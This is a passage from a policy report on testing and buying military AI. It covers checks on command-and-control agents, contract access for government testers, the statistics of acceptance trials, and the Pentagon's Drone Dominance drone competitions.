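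Finally, testers can measure the variation between runs by fixing the model, tools and starting memory and running one scenario many times. If the agent never loses track of a ship in 300 runs, the 3/n rule supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it would lose track of one in fewer than about 1% of runs of that scenario. Testing the agent with a month of accumulated memory would require separate runs. Testers also need to measure this variation before they can judge whether a change improves the agent. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

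All four claims could be true of a useless agent. It could stay within its mission, follow the rules and behave consistently, yet deliver the map too late or give the crew no new information. The claims are mostly about safety and predictability, so they would not support the Pentagon's claim about mission performance.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Evidence about a language model expires when the vendor replaces the model. An agent's memory also grows, so evidence about the agent can expire even while the model stays the same. Richard and colleagues conclude that fielding an agent must be a continuing decision, with conditions under which the evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. For the naval agent, the evidence might expire after 90 days, when a new sensor is added, or when the agent's behaviour falls outside the range measured in testing, whichever comes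 first.

One way to update the test evidence once an agent is in service is to keep a frozen copy of the tested version and give it a sample of the live inputs that the fielded agent receives. If the two disagree on 2% of ship identifications in the first week, which is ordinary variation between runs, and on 15% in the eighth, memory has probably changed how the fielded agent behaves. The change may be an improvement, for instance if the agent has learned to recognise the local fishing fleet, so someone has to check which version is right when they disagree, using ships whose identity is certain.

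Automatic alarms also need a fixed reference. If the software compares each week only with the week before and raises an alarm at a change of five percentage points, an agent that drifts by one point a week will be 20 points off after 20 weeks without triggering the alarm. Comparing each week with the original test would trigger the alarm after five weeks.

After an officer deletes a false report from an agent's memory, the false information may remain in summaries the agent sent to other agents and in plans that rely on those summaries. Richard and colleagues want corrections to reach everything that depends on the deleted report within the time the mission allows, but they say this is often difficult with current designs.

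A headquarters needs to know how large a change should trigger a new test, and what to do if the test evidence lapses in the middle of a battle. Switching off an agent the staff depends on could be more dangerous than keeping it. A sensible rule for when evidence expires would therefore include a fallback, such as requiring an officer to confirm every change to the map until testers have renewed the evidence.

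### The limits of the study

Richard and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They used public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They chose interviewees through personal relationships. They ran no experiment, and mostly inferred that the test methods do not suit agents by comparing descriptions of the methods with the properties of agents. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in command and control. The study gives good reasons to doubt broad claims about agents, but it does not show how often agents would fail in a headquarters.

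The largest gap is human supervision. The paper identifies it as an assumption that agents weaken, but does not assess how testers could support that assumption, because that requires experiments with people and a measured baseline for the agent's behaviour. Yet the Pentagon stresses human supervision more than any other safeguard in its description of Agent Network.

Nobody can judge whether officers trust an agent too much without knowing how reliable it is. But some tests with officers could start now. Testers could plant false ship positions on the map, vary the number of proposals per hour, and count how many errors officers catch in time.

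### Are a small mission and a slow start enough?

A defender of agents could reply that nobody has to field the difficult version first. A headquarters can restrict an agent until the old assumptions roughly hold again, though each restriction has a cost:

| Restriction | Assumption it helps restore | What the headquarters gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only, with no power to send orders | Bounded behaviour | Staff must enter every order themselves |
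| A fixed list of sources and tools | Specifiable inputs and fixed connections | A new ally's sensors have to wait for a test |
| Memory wiped after each watch | Evidence that stays current | The next officer loses useful context |
| No delegation to other agents | Parts that predict the whole | Large planning tasks take longer |
| A cap on proposals per hour | Workable supervision | Some opportunities pass |

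This is a strong reply, and Richard and colleagues accept much of it, since they also recommend bounded missions and staged fielding. An agent under all five restrictions could still save a staff hours of searching. But the restrictions remove much of what makes agents attractive to a commander and fit poorly with a common network that covers everything from planning to strikes. Early success with the restricted version would not show that the full version is safe.

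Army Cyber Command is introducing AI agents gradually. It began developing them for a few cyber roles in April 2026 and has since added more. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, its commander, says in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that people still check all of the agents' work. He says the command retrains agents where necessary and will give them more autonomy as they demonstrate what they can do.

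Whether a command can safely stop checking an agent's work depends on how much evidence it requires first. If reviewers find no errors in 200 tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, the 95% upper bound given by the 3/n rule. If the command then let the agent chain 20 such tasks together without review, and errors were independent, up to 26% of the chains could contain an error. If reviewers had only a 50% chance of noticing each error, the error rate could be as high as 3%, and up to 46% of the chains could contain one. Retraining the agent adds further uncertainty, because the 200 tasks were done by an earlier version.

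## Writing an AI test requirement into a contract

Testers need access to a system to plant false reports in an agent's inputs or rerun old questions on a new model, and a company usually controls that access. The company also knows which data the model learned from and where it has failed before. The testers belong to a separate government organisation that had no part in building it. The government has to buy anything they need from the company, such as training data, a copy of the model or an engineer's time, and normally does so in the contract for the system itself. If the contract leaves something out, the company can refuse to supply it or charge what it likes.

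### Testers who arrive too late

In December 2025 GAO published an audit of weapons testing that shows how contracts come to omit what testers need. Officials from nearly half the programmes it reviewed had not asked testers for advice while writing their acquisition strategy, the plan for buying a system. Air Force testers said they rely on acquisition staff to obtain a contractor's models and data, which sometimes took an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers blamed incentives, saying many programme managers put off testing while they deal with other problems.

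GAO recommended that the Pentagon require testers to contribute to acquisition strategies, including on access to digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to the real system. It also recommended testing in short, repeated rounds with regular user feedback. The Pentagon and the services agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which concerned user feedback. According to GAO, all 13 were still open in March 2026, and most of the planned completion dates fall between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

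The audit covers weapons in general and compares Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies, so it does not prove that early advice from testers would make military programmes faster. But the extra year of negotiation is direct evidence that late advice can cause delays. The delays are probably longer for AI, because testers also need the developer's training data. GAO finished its draft months before the November 2025 procurement overhaul, which ordered officials to reduce test oversight, so the audit does not assess whether the overhaul will help involve testers earlier.

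### What the manual tells programmes to secure

The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI tells testers to work with the programme manager on the contract. It lists what they should seek, and allows them to add to the list:

- access to the developer's computing environment and to the network on which it keeps track of versions
- the training and validation datasets
- the models, including their design and their trained parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training)
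- the training methods, such as how the developer chose the model's settings
- documents that support claims about safety, software, hardware and mission performance
- software that imitates parts of the system, and documents that define how the parts connect

The testers need enough detail to check the developer's performance results. Elsewhere, the manual makes the programme manager responsible for obtaining data rights and for providing the computers and data needed for testing and retraining.

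These are sensible demands, but they bind the programme manager, not the company. The manual contains no contract wording, so each programme has to negotiate its own. It also has to buy data rights, because access only lets a tester look at a model, while data rights determine who may copy it, change it or pass it on. A programme could have its own copy of the model under a licence that forbids giving it to a test company.

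The best time to ask for the training data is before the contract is awarded, while several companies are competing to win it. Afterwards the programme can get the data from only one company and has less power to negotiate.

### When the vendor will not open the model

A small firm that builds a vehicle detector for the Army may agree to everything on the manual's list, but a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers probably won't. The trained parameters are its main product, and anyone with a copy could compete with it. Its training data may include material licensed from others that it has no right to pass on. The contractor may also have built its product on another company's model, in which case it cannot hand over the parameters.

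A buyer can still bargain for something between a sealed model and a full copy:

| Access | What testers can do | What they still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Send questions to the vendor's server | Score the answers | Whether the vendor has changed the model or kept the questions |
| Run a fixed version on a government computer | Repeat a test exactly and keep the questions secret | What the model learned from |
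| Also inspect records at the vendor's premises | Look for test items in the training data | Whether the records are complete |
| Hold the model and data, with rights to use them | Retrain the model and measure how much the results vary | Very little |

For most commercial models, the second level seems to be the minimum a military buyer should accept if the model's answers affect targets or orders. The first level is enough for models used to draft memos.

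The US government's newest standard contract terms for language models come from a civilian agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government. GSA issued them as a contract clause on 28 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It is a class deviation, which means it departs from GSA's regulations and serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule after public comment. The clause covers GSA's procurements, so it presumably does not apply to contracts that the Pentagon awards itself.

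Several of its terms would be useful to a military tester. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. MeriTalk reports that contractors may not train on government data without express permission, which should stop a vendor from training its next model on the test questions. If a system works in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps it records, which would help testers judge an agent's whole sequence of actions.

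The clause is weaker on changes to the model. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that degrades performance, weakens safeguards or increases bias. But an update that raises the average score while ruining the answers on ammunition tables may not look like a degradation to the vendor, in which case no report is due. The June presidential memorandum is stricter and calls for agencies to approve material changes beforehand. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) also points out that a contractor building on another company's model is responsible for meeting the clause but may depend on that company to learn of changes.

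### Rewriting "detect 90% of vehicles"

Access is of little use unless the contract states what the testers should find out. Suppose the Army wants software for the small drone in the earlier example, and the draft contract states that the software "shall detect 90% of vehicles". A program that raises an alarm on every image would comply. So would a program that detects only tanks on sand at noon, if the vendor chooses the test images.

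The buyer should first decide what each kind of error costs. Suppose that a typical flight passes ten enemy vehicles. Product A finds 95% of them and raises 30 false alarms per flight, while product B finds 88% and raises six. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the commander considers one missed vehicle as bad as 20 false alarms, the cost of a flight in false alarms is:

- product A: 0.5 × 20 + 30 = 40
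- product B: 1.2 × 20 + 6 = 30

Product B is better, although the draft contract would exclude it. If a missed vehicle were as bad as 50 false alarms, A would be better, scoring 55 to B's 66 (lower is better). The two products are equal when a missed vehicle is as bad as about 34 false alarms, so the commander only has to decide whether the figure is above or below 34.

The 90% target should also apply to the crew and the software together. Crews watch the video too, and if they spot a third of the vehicles that product B misses and dismiss none that it finds, the crew and software together find 92%. Before writing the contract, the buyer can measure what share of vehicles crews find without the software. If they already find 89%, a target of 90% is not worth paying for.

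A usable requirement might then contain these terms:

| Term | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Mission decision | The crew decides whether to report a vehicle to the artillery as a target. |
| Operating envelope | Daylight or dusk; clear air or haze; sand, grass or gravel; 300 to 800 metres from the vehicle; 12 listed vehicle types, with or without nets. |
| Costs of error | One missed vehicle counts as 20 false alarms. Reporting a civilian vehicle has its own limit. |
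| Human role | A trained crew of two checks every alarm and may report vehicles that the software missed. |
| Independent test dataset | The testers hold images from places and flights that the vendor has never seen, and use them to screen each version before live trials. |
| Acceptance rule | Crews miss at most two vehicles in 61 trials, make at most ten false reports in 8.5 hours over empty ground, and report none of 59 civilian vehicles. |
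| Access rights | The testers may run a fixed version on their own computers, inspect the training data and version records, and share them with a test company. |
| Retest triggers | Retraining, a new camera, a new vehicle type, or more than three misses in a quarterly check of 20 planted vehicles. |
| Payment | 40% on delivery of the software and the access, 40% on acceptance, and 20% over two years if the quarterly checks go well. |

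The last trigger needs a numerical threshold because a few misses will happen by chance. A team that still finds 95% of vehicles would set it off in 1.6% of checks, while a team that had dropped to 70% would set it off in 89%. Holding back a fifth of the money gives the vendor a reason to repair the fault.

### Where the sample sizes come from

The acceptance rule has to make it unlikely that a team whose true success rate is 90% or lower will pass by luck. At exactly 90%, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 trials and 4.7% for 29, which is why the detector tests described earlier needed 29 successes in a row for 95% confidence. If the rule allows up to two failures, the chance of passing is:

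0.9ⁿ + n(0.1)(0.9)ⁿ⁻¹ + [n(n − 1)/2](0.1)²(0.9)ⁿ⁻²

For 60 trials this comes to 5.3%, and for 61 it is 4.9%.

The shorter test is cheaper and equally hard on bad products, but it also rejects many good ones:

| True success rate | Passes 29 trials with no failure | Passes 61 trials with at most 2 failures | Passes 180 trials with at most 11 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 41% | 81% |
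| 98% | 56% | 88% | over 99% |

A product that lets crews find 95% of vehicles comfortably meets the requirement but would fail the 29-trial test more than three times in four. Longer tests mostly reduce the risk that a good vendor fails by chance and that the buyer rejects the best product as a result.

The testers have to choose the number of trials before they start. Suppose they plan 29 trials with no failures allowed, but extend the test to 46 after one failure (where one is allowed) and to 61 after a second (where two are allowed). A team that succeeds in 90% of trials would pass any one of these tests less than 5% of the time, but it would pass 9% of the time if the testers extended the test in this way.

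The other two limits work in a similar way. If crews made two false reports an hour, they would make 17 on average in 8.5 hours, and would make ten or fewer only about 5% of the time. For civilian vehicles, 59 trials without an error show that the crews would report fewer than 5% of them as targets, but that may still be far too many. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 such trials, so a buyer who needs a much lower rate has to add safeguards outside the test, such as a second sensor or a check by another headquarters.

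All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but pictures from the same flight share the same light and often the same vehicle, so their results tend to be correlated. With m pictures per flight and a correlation ρ between their results, n pictures are worth only about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.5, 61 pictures are worth about 11. The results also apply only to conditions like those the testers sampled, which is why the contract above leaves snow out of the envelope.

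### A pass mark or a map

A fixed pass mark turns the whole envelope into one yes or no. The alternative is to require a map of performance, which shows where the system works and where it fails. Suppose testers run 40 trials in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Vehicles found | True rate is at least (95% confidence) | Instruction to crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 39 of 40 | 89% | Use the software |
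| Dusk | 31 of 40 | 64% | Use it, but search the video too |
| Snow | 18 of 40 | 31% | Switch it off |

The product averages 73% across the three conditions, so it would fail a 90% pass mark. But a unit that mostly flies on clear days would lose a useful tool if the Army rejected it. The map also shows crews when to stop trusting the software, which Maven's users had to discover for themselves as the weather changed.

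The manual already requires something close to a map, since testers must define the whole operational space and explain how the system performs across it. In a 2023 paper described by GAO, a Pentagon test official expects requirements to move from separate performance figures to "system behaviors" that testers evaluate continuously. However, a contracting officer cannot use either document to decide whether to pay. A pass mark suits purchases where someone has to choose between products or release money, and where the conditions of use are few and familiar. A map suits a system that will work in many conditions, provided that crews can tell which one they are in, which is easier with snow than with a change in the enemy's paint.

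Vendors and programme managers can game both. The easiest way to beat a pass mark is to change the mix of trials. If a team finds 98% of vehicles in clear weather and 60% in snow, and a fifth of the trials are in snow, its average is 90.4% and it has a 6% chance of passing the 61-trial test. If the vendor persuades the buyer to hold only one trial in 20 in snow, the average rises to 96.1% and the chance of passing to 57%, even though the software hasn't changed. A vendor can also ask for retakes, since a team that finds exactly 90% of vehicles on average has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

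If a contract requires only a map of the conditions in which a system works and those in which it doesn't, no vendor has to fail the test. A vendor can describe every weakness as a limitation, define the conditions narrowly around the system's successes, and leave the difficult ones untested. Readers can easily mistake an untested condition for one in which nothing went wrong. The buyer can prevent much of this by fixing the test conditions beforehand, prohibiting use in any untested condition, and stating the smallest range of conditions in which the system must work to be worth buying.

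The contract could also combine the two by setting a pass mark for the conditions the unit cannot do without, requiring a map of the rest, and paying a bonus for each further condition in which the product passes. The vendor would then have a reason to keep improving the software after it reached 90% on a clear day.

### What programme offices have to write down

Pentagon rules do not make it easy for a programme office to write such a contract. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software in short cycles. They invented a programme for targeting software that combines images, radar and intercepted signals, runs on computers near the front, and recommends targets to a person. They traced this programme and, for comparison, an ordinary flight-planning programme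 through the pathway's planning phase. At five points they checked whether the rules gave the programme office clear instructions (explicit), relevant but vague ones (partial), or none (absent).

| Concern | Rating | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Origin of training data, quality of labels, version control |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the office finds separate guidance on testing AI |
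| Security and traceability | Partial | Which data and model went into each release |
| Upkeep | Partial | How much decline should trigger retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | How reviewers check that an operator can override the software |

The ordinary rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. The targeting software had trouble because the Pentagon's AI policies are often not reflected in the documents a programme office has to produce, which Lugo and Davis call a policy-to-artifact gap. An office might therefore buy enough rights to field the first version and later find that nobody kept the labels it needs for retraining. It might also approve a retrained model as an ordinary software update, without testing how the model's behaviour had changed.

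They recommend an AI branch of the pathway, with a compulsory data annex and a support plan that lists the triggers for monitoring, retraining, returning to an older version and new approval. This would help offices with no AI specialist, because officials can only negotiate for things they know they need. But it could also produce well-formatted annexes with little useful information, so the annex would need to include numbers, such as the three misses in 20 above.

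The study is a careful reading of rules, but it does not show how often real programmes go wrong. One analyst made all the ratings, and the targeting programme is imaginary and followed only through the planning phase. The list of governing documents includes the Pentagon's 2020 instruction on testing but not the 2024 operational test manual, which requires programmes to set criteria for new tests. Including the manual might have improved the rating for upkeep, but it leaves the thresholds to each programme, so the study's main criticism still holds.

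### Hiring the testers

A programme office without its own testers can hire contractors. Tradewinds AI's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* describes a standing agreement that the Pentagon's chief AI office manages with an Army contracting command. It sets terms with several contractors in advance, so an office can place an order without negotiating a new contract. Any federal agency may use it without paying an ordering fee. The services include buying or developing test tools, connecting them to an agency's systems, and using them to test AI models.

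This makes it easier to find people who can run a test, which matters more now that the operational test office has lost so many staff. However, the agreement cannot give these testers access to another company's model. The programme still has to get that access from the developer, along with the right to share the model with a third party. It should also check that the company it hires does not sell its own AI to the same customer or hope to work for the developer next.

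### Cost, secrecy and reluctant vendors

If one live trial costs $4,000 (an invented figure), 61 trials cost $244,000 and 180 cost $720,000. The 180-trial test would add 1.4% to a $50 million contract but 72% to a $1 million one. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers depend on programmes to pay for their tools, and that smaller programmes struggle to do so.

The buyer can cut testing costs by screening products on stored images and running live trials only on those that do well. It can also stop a 61-trial test at the third failure, because the product can no longer pass. A team that finds only 70% of vehicles would reach its third failure after ten trials on average, so most of the money goes on testing products that might be worth buying. For a cheap tool whose mistakes do little harm, a short test or none may be the right choice.

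Vendors may also decline to bid if the terms are too intrusive. They disputed GSA's AI clause for six months. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI of every kind. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that this draft also banned AI components from outside the United States. By June GSA had dropped the ban, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets among the other concessions.

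Objections continued, with PSC (2026), a contractors' association, calling some of the duties unworkable for developers who publish their models' parameters. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also complained. GSA narrowed the clause again, and Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found some of its earlier critics relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

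This history does not show how many companies would have refused to bid, since a company risks much less by complaining about a draft than by losing a customer. It does suggest that vendors object more to open-ended duties and to losing control of their property than to tests of their products. The final clause gives the government broad rights to assess a model and lets contractors keep their existing technology. A military buyer could go further by asking vendors to quote one price for a sealed model and another for a model that testers can inspect. A vendor that chose to supply a sealed model would have to pass more outside trials. Longer tests also help, because a company with a good product has less reason to avoid a test it has an 81% chance of passing than one it has a 23% chance of passing.

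Secret test data could be unfair to a vendor, which may lose 40% of its payment over pictures it has never seen. The testers could also make mistakes, and if they label 3% of the vehicles incorrectly, a perfect product would fail a 61-trial test 28% of the time. The buyer can give vendors the labelling rules, the mix of conditions and a few dozen sample pictures without revealing the rest. The manual requires each programme to appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test datasets, and the same person could hear disputes about labels. Any picture the vendor sees during a dispute should leave the secret set.

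### Requirements that age faster than contracts

The threat described in a contract can change while the contract is still in force. GAO found that 79 of the Pentagon's major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. Software is quicker to deliver, but an enemy can put new netting on its tanks in an afternoon. A contract's list of 12 vehicle types may be out of date before the first trial, and the vendor can insist on the list it agreed to.

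Some terms go out of date much more slowly than others. The crew will still have to decide whether to report a vehicle, and the arithmetic of 61 trials will not change. The contract can keep terms like these in its main text and put the vehicle types, weather and camouflage in an annex that the buyer may revise every six months. The parties would agree the price of a revision beforehand, perhaps a fixed sum per new vehicle type, so that the vendor cannot set its own price during a war. The vendor will probably ask for more money at the start to cover the risk of agreeing prices in advance.

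An annex of this kind still depends on someone noticing that the enemy has changed and having pictures to prove it. If the Army has only five photographs of a new vehicle, it cannot run a sound test, and the contract should list the vehicle as outside the envelope. A buyer that expects the list to change constantly may do better to hold regular field competitions than to keep amending one vendor's contract, though it would still have to decide beforehand how to score them.

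## Drone Dominance: buying through competitive field trials

A buyer can invite companies to a test range and order from those that do best, instead of writing a detailed requirement. The Pentagon has bought small attack drones this way since launching its Drone Dominance programme in December 2025. The programme's stated aims are to arm combat units quickly with cheap, expendable drones and to build up American industry. The Pentagon intends to buy more than 200,000 of the drones by 2027.

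Most of the drones are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video until they hit the target and explode. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the invitation to the second phase, gives a budget of $1.1 billion for four phases. The Pentagon announces prices and quantities before a trial called a Gauntlet, then orders from the companies that place well in it.

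### How a flight becomes an order

Gauntlet I began at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 17 February 2026 and lasted two weeks. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Travis Metz, who leads the programme, told senators that 25 companies took part, but DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) lists 26. Soldiers, marines and special operations troops flew the drones after about two hours of training on each. They attacked stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away, then a target in an urban area. Vendors' pilots flew an optional strike with live warheads.

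Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that evaluators scored accuracy, set-up time and the time taken to find the target. The programme combined these results, operators' ratings and an assessment of each company's production capacity into a score out of 100. Skycutter, a British company with a Ukrainian partner, came first with 99.3, and Neros, a Californian company, came second with 87.5. Eleven companies qualified for orders, with up to 2,500 drones for first place and 1,500 for eleventh. The Pentagon planned to buy a total of 30,000 drones for about $150 million.

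The second phase had more stages:

1. Application. Companies declared that their drones met a short list of minimum requirements.
2. Qualifier. In June, 49 companies brought 79 systems to Camp Grayling, Michigan, and flew them with their own pilots. Long-range drones had to fly at least 10 kilometres. Close-quarters drones had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room.
3. Production test. The best had to deliver 120 drones on schedule at a fixed price. A company that missed the deadline would lose both the payment and its place.
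4. Gauntlet II. Troops flew the drones at Fort Carson, Colorado, from 24 August to 2 September, after about three days' planned training. They attacked targets from 15 kilometres or at close quarters, and repeated part of each run at night.
5. Orders. The invitation projected 8,000 drones for first place in each mission, falling by 1,000 per place to 4,000 for fifth. It set prices of $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, plus $3,250 per munition.

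Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that 23 platforms from 19 companies made 1,858 flights in Gauntlet II, and that the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Nine companies shared the ten winning places. Neros came first at close quarters and third in long-range strike. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that Neros received an order for 14,000 drones, which matches the projected quantities. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range mission and an order for 8,000.

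The latest trial, Gauntlet 2.5, was for reusable drones that drop bombs. Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, competed at Camp Grayling on 13 November. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition* reports that $32 million for 1,200 drones was at stake. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a ranking yet.

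S2MARTS told vendors in the second phase that the government would not share its scoring method or explain to losers why they lost. The total score combines flying and manufacturing, so the weight given to each can decide the winner. Suppose one drone scores 80 for its missions and 60 for production, while another scores 70 and 85. If missions carry 80% of the weight, the first wins by 76 to 73. If they carry 70%, the second wins by 74.5 to 74. Without the weights, a unit can't tell whether the top drone flew best or won because of its production score.

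### Piloted drones with some automatic guidance

Human pilots flew the drones in Gauntlet I. Skycutter's winning entry trailed a fibre-optic cable that carried the pilot's commands and the video. According to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Metz said that many successful attack runs used some form of automated terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. He did not say how many.

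For the second phase, S2MARTS listed automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one operator, and autonomous navigation as features of interest. None was required, but the government expected drones with such features to do better than purely manual ones. Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to "an operator-selected target". Perennial claims its winning drone is capable of "precise, autonomous engagement" but does not explain what the software decided. Military operators were again due to fly the drones in Gauntlet 2.5, and the published accounts do not show how much autonomy the bombers used.

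The rankings therefore reflect how well the pilot and drone perform together. If a pilot finds a truck, selects it and lets the software steer for the last few hundred metres, the hit does not show that the software could have found the truck alone. The Pentagon's June announcement, carried by Alaska Native News as *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, nevertheless describes the future fleet as "artificial intelligence-enabled". To measure what the AI contributes, testers could fly the same drone with the guidance on and off, in random order, and record whether the pilot or the software chose each target.

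### What a field trial can miss

The main advantage of a trial is that it tests the whole drone in the hands of its users. Officials wrote on the programme's website, "We are not buying drones based on paper requirements." Metz said some companies did badly even though their hardware could in theory do the mission, because their controls, manuals or training could not make an average soldier competent in about two hours. Those drones would have met a requirement for range and payload alone.

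A trial also allows solutions the buyer didn't foresee. The pine trees at Fort Benning weakened radio signals more than the organisers had intended, but drones on fibre-optic cables stayed under control. The winner used such a cable, so a requirement for a radio link would have excluded it.

But without a written pass mark, a ranking can't show whether even the best entrant is good enough. The programme partly addresses this by setting minimum requirements and reserving the right to choose fewer winners. In the second phase it also added written rules that banned Chinese motors and batteries and required every drone to have a wireless link, even if it also used a cable.

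A trial can test only a few conditions. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the first round's long-range mission had no jamming and that its night strike was optional and unranked. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes Skycutter's win to its resistance to jamming, but Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the first phase did not test resistance to counter-drone systems.

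For Gauntlet II, the organisers brought in three electronic-warfare companies. One of them, Phantom Defense of Ukraine, says it jammed drones there, according to LB.ua's *РЕБ української Phantom Defense випробували у США в межах програми Drone Dominance* (2026). 24 Канал's *Українська РЕБ глушила дрони на військовій базі США* notes that the company did not publish how many drones it jammed, which models, or how often it failed. Readers of the ranking therefore cannot tell whether the winners resisted jamming well or only better than the other entrants.

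The trial's timing also limits what it can measure. Ten days in a Colorado summer provide little evidence of how a drone flies in snow or after two years in a depot. The vendors built the test drones within weeks of the trial, and later drones from the same factory may contain a different motor. Later software updates can also change how the guidance behaves.

The programme's evidence of progress is hard to interpret too. Officials said that all 11 platforms in the long-range part of Gauntlet II reached 15 kilometres, while only 24% of drones in Gauntlet I reached 10 kilometres. The Gauntlet II figure may count a platform as successful after one good flight, whereas the Gauntlet I figure may count individual drones. Operators also had much more training for Gauntlet II. The drones probably improved, but these figures do not show by how much.

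### Two hits and an $18 million order

Gauntlet I had roughly 800 sorties, or about 32 per company. In a hypothetical case, two long-range drones, A and B, each fly 32 sorties. A hits the target 24 times (75%) and B hits it 22 times (69%). If hits alone decide the ranking, and A finishes fifth and B sixth, A wins an order for 4,000 drones worth $18 million, excluding munitions, and B wins nothing.

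The standard error of the difference between two hit rates p₁ and p₂, with n independent sorties each, is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Drone A's observed hit rate was 6 percentage points higher than drone B's. The standard error of that difference is about 11 points, giving a 95% margin of error of about 22, so B could easily be the better drone. If both drones had a true hit rate of 72%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two hits about two times in three.

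Now suppose that A really is better, with a true rate of 75% against B's 70%. The chance that B still scores more hits falls only slowly as the trial grows:

| Sorties per drone | B scores more hits | The two tie |
|---|---|---|
| 32, about the Gauntlet I average | 28% | 10% |
| 81, about the Gauntlet II average | 21% | 5% |

Testers would need about 1,250 sorties per drone, two-thirds of all the sorties in Gauntlet II, to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would probably need even more, because sorties that share a pilot or an afternoon's weather are not independent. Metz acknowledged that both added noise.

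Some published scores were much closer than those in this example. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* gives the companies in eighth to eleventh place 70.3, 70.2, 70.1 and 70.0 points. The formula does not apply directly to these totals because they include opinions and factory assessments. Still, a gap of a tenth of a point is very weak grounds for ordering more from one company than another. Skycutter's lead of almost 12 points is more convincing, although the top score in any contest tends to include some luck, as with the best entry in DASH 3.

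Repeated success is better evidence than one score. Neros came second in the first trial, then first and third in the two missions of the second. Skycutter dropped to fourth in long-range strike and missed the top five at close quarters. XTEND, Vector and Swarm Defense won places after failing to win any in March. Better drones, different missions and luck could all explain these changes.

Choosing the slightly worse of two drones hurts the buyer much less than it hurts the losing vendor. If the Army chose B, it would get about five fewer hits per hundred drones, but A's maker would lose the whole order. The case for more testing is therefore weak when drones' hit rates differ by only a few percentage points. It is much stronger when a hidden weakness, such as a radio that one common jammer can defeat, could ground thousands of drones at once.

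### Late deliveries after Gauntlet I

The problems reported since the first selection mostly concern supply. The first winners had to deliver half their orders within two and a half months and the rest 75 days later. In early June, Tech Times found on the public leaderboard that the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones from ten of the eleven winners. Neros had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, while the other nine companies together had shipped about 560. In August, Roblin reported that a lack of parts was slowing deliveries (*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026).

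Tech Times attributes the missing orders for 10,000 drones to Napatree, the third-placed company, which had no contract yet. That can't be the whole explanation, because no company was due an order for more than 2,500. Later in June Metz said, "We have ordered 30,000, which are being delivered now". Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon placed more orders in between. Metz had already warned that some companies would struggle to increase production, and called such turnover "a feature, not a bug".

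The second phase has stricter terms, which the programme set before these reports. It cuts payment by 20% for drones that arrive more than five months after the order, and may cancel deliveries after eight months. The production test also screens out companies that cannot build in quantity, but it requires a much lower production rate than a large order does. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that companies had about five weeks to deliver the 120 drones, a rate of 24 a week. An order for 8,000 in five months requires about 370 a week.

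### Testing the drones that arrive

The programme could repeat the trial for only the few drones nearest the cut-off, rather than all 23. Each operator would fly both drones in a pair against the same target on the same day, in random order, as in the test suggested for the DASH crews. If the result were still too close to call, the Pentagon could split the order, which would also keep a second factory running in case the first ran short of parts.

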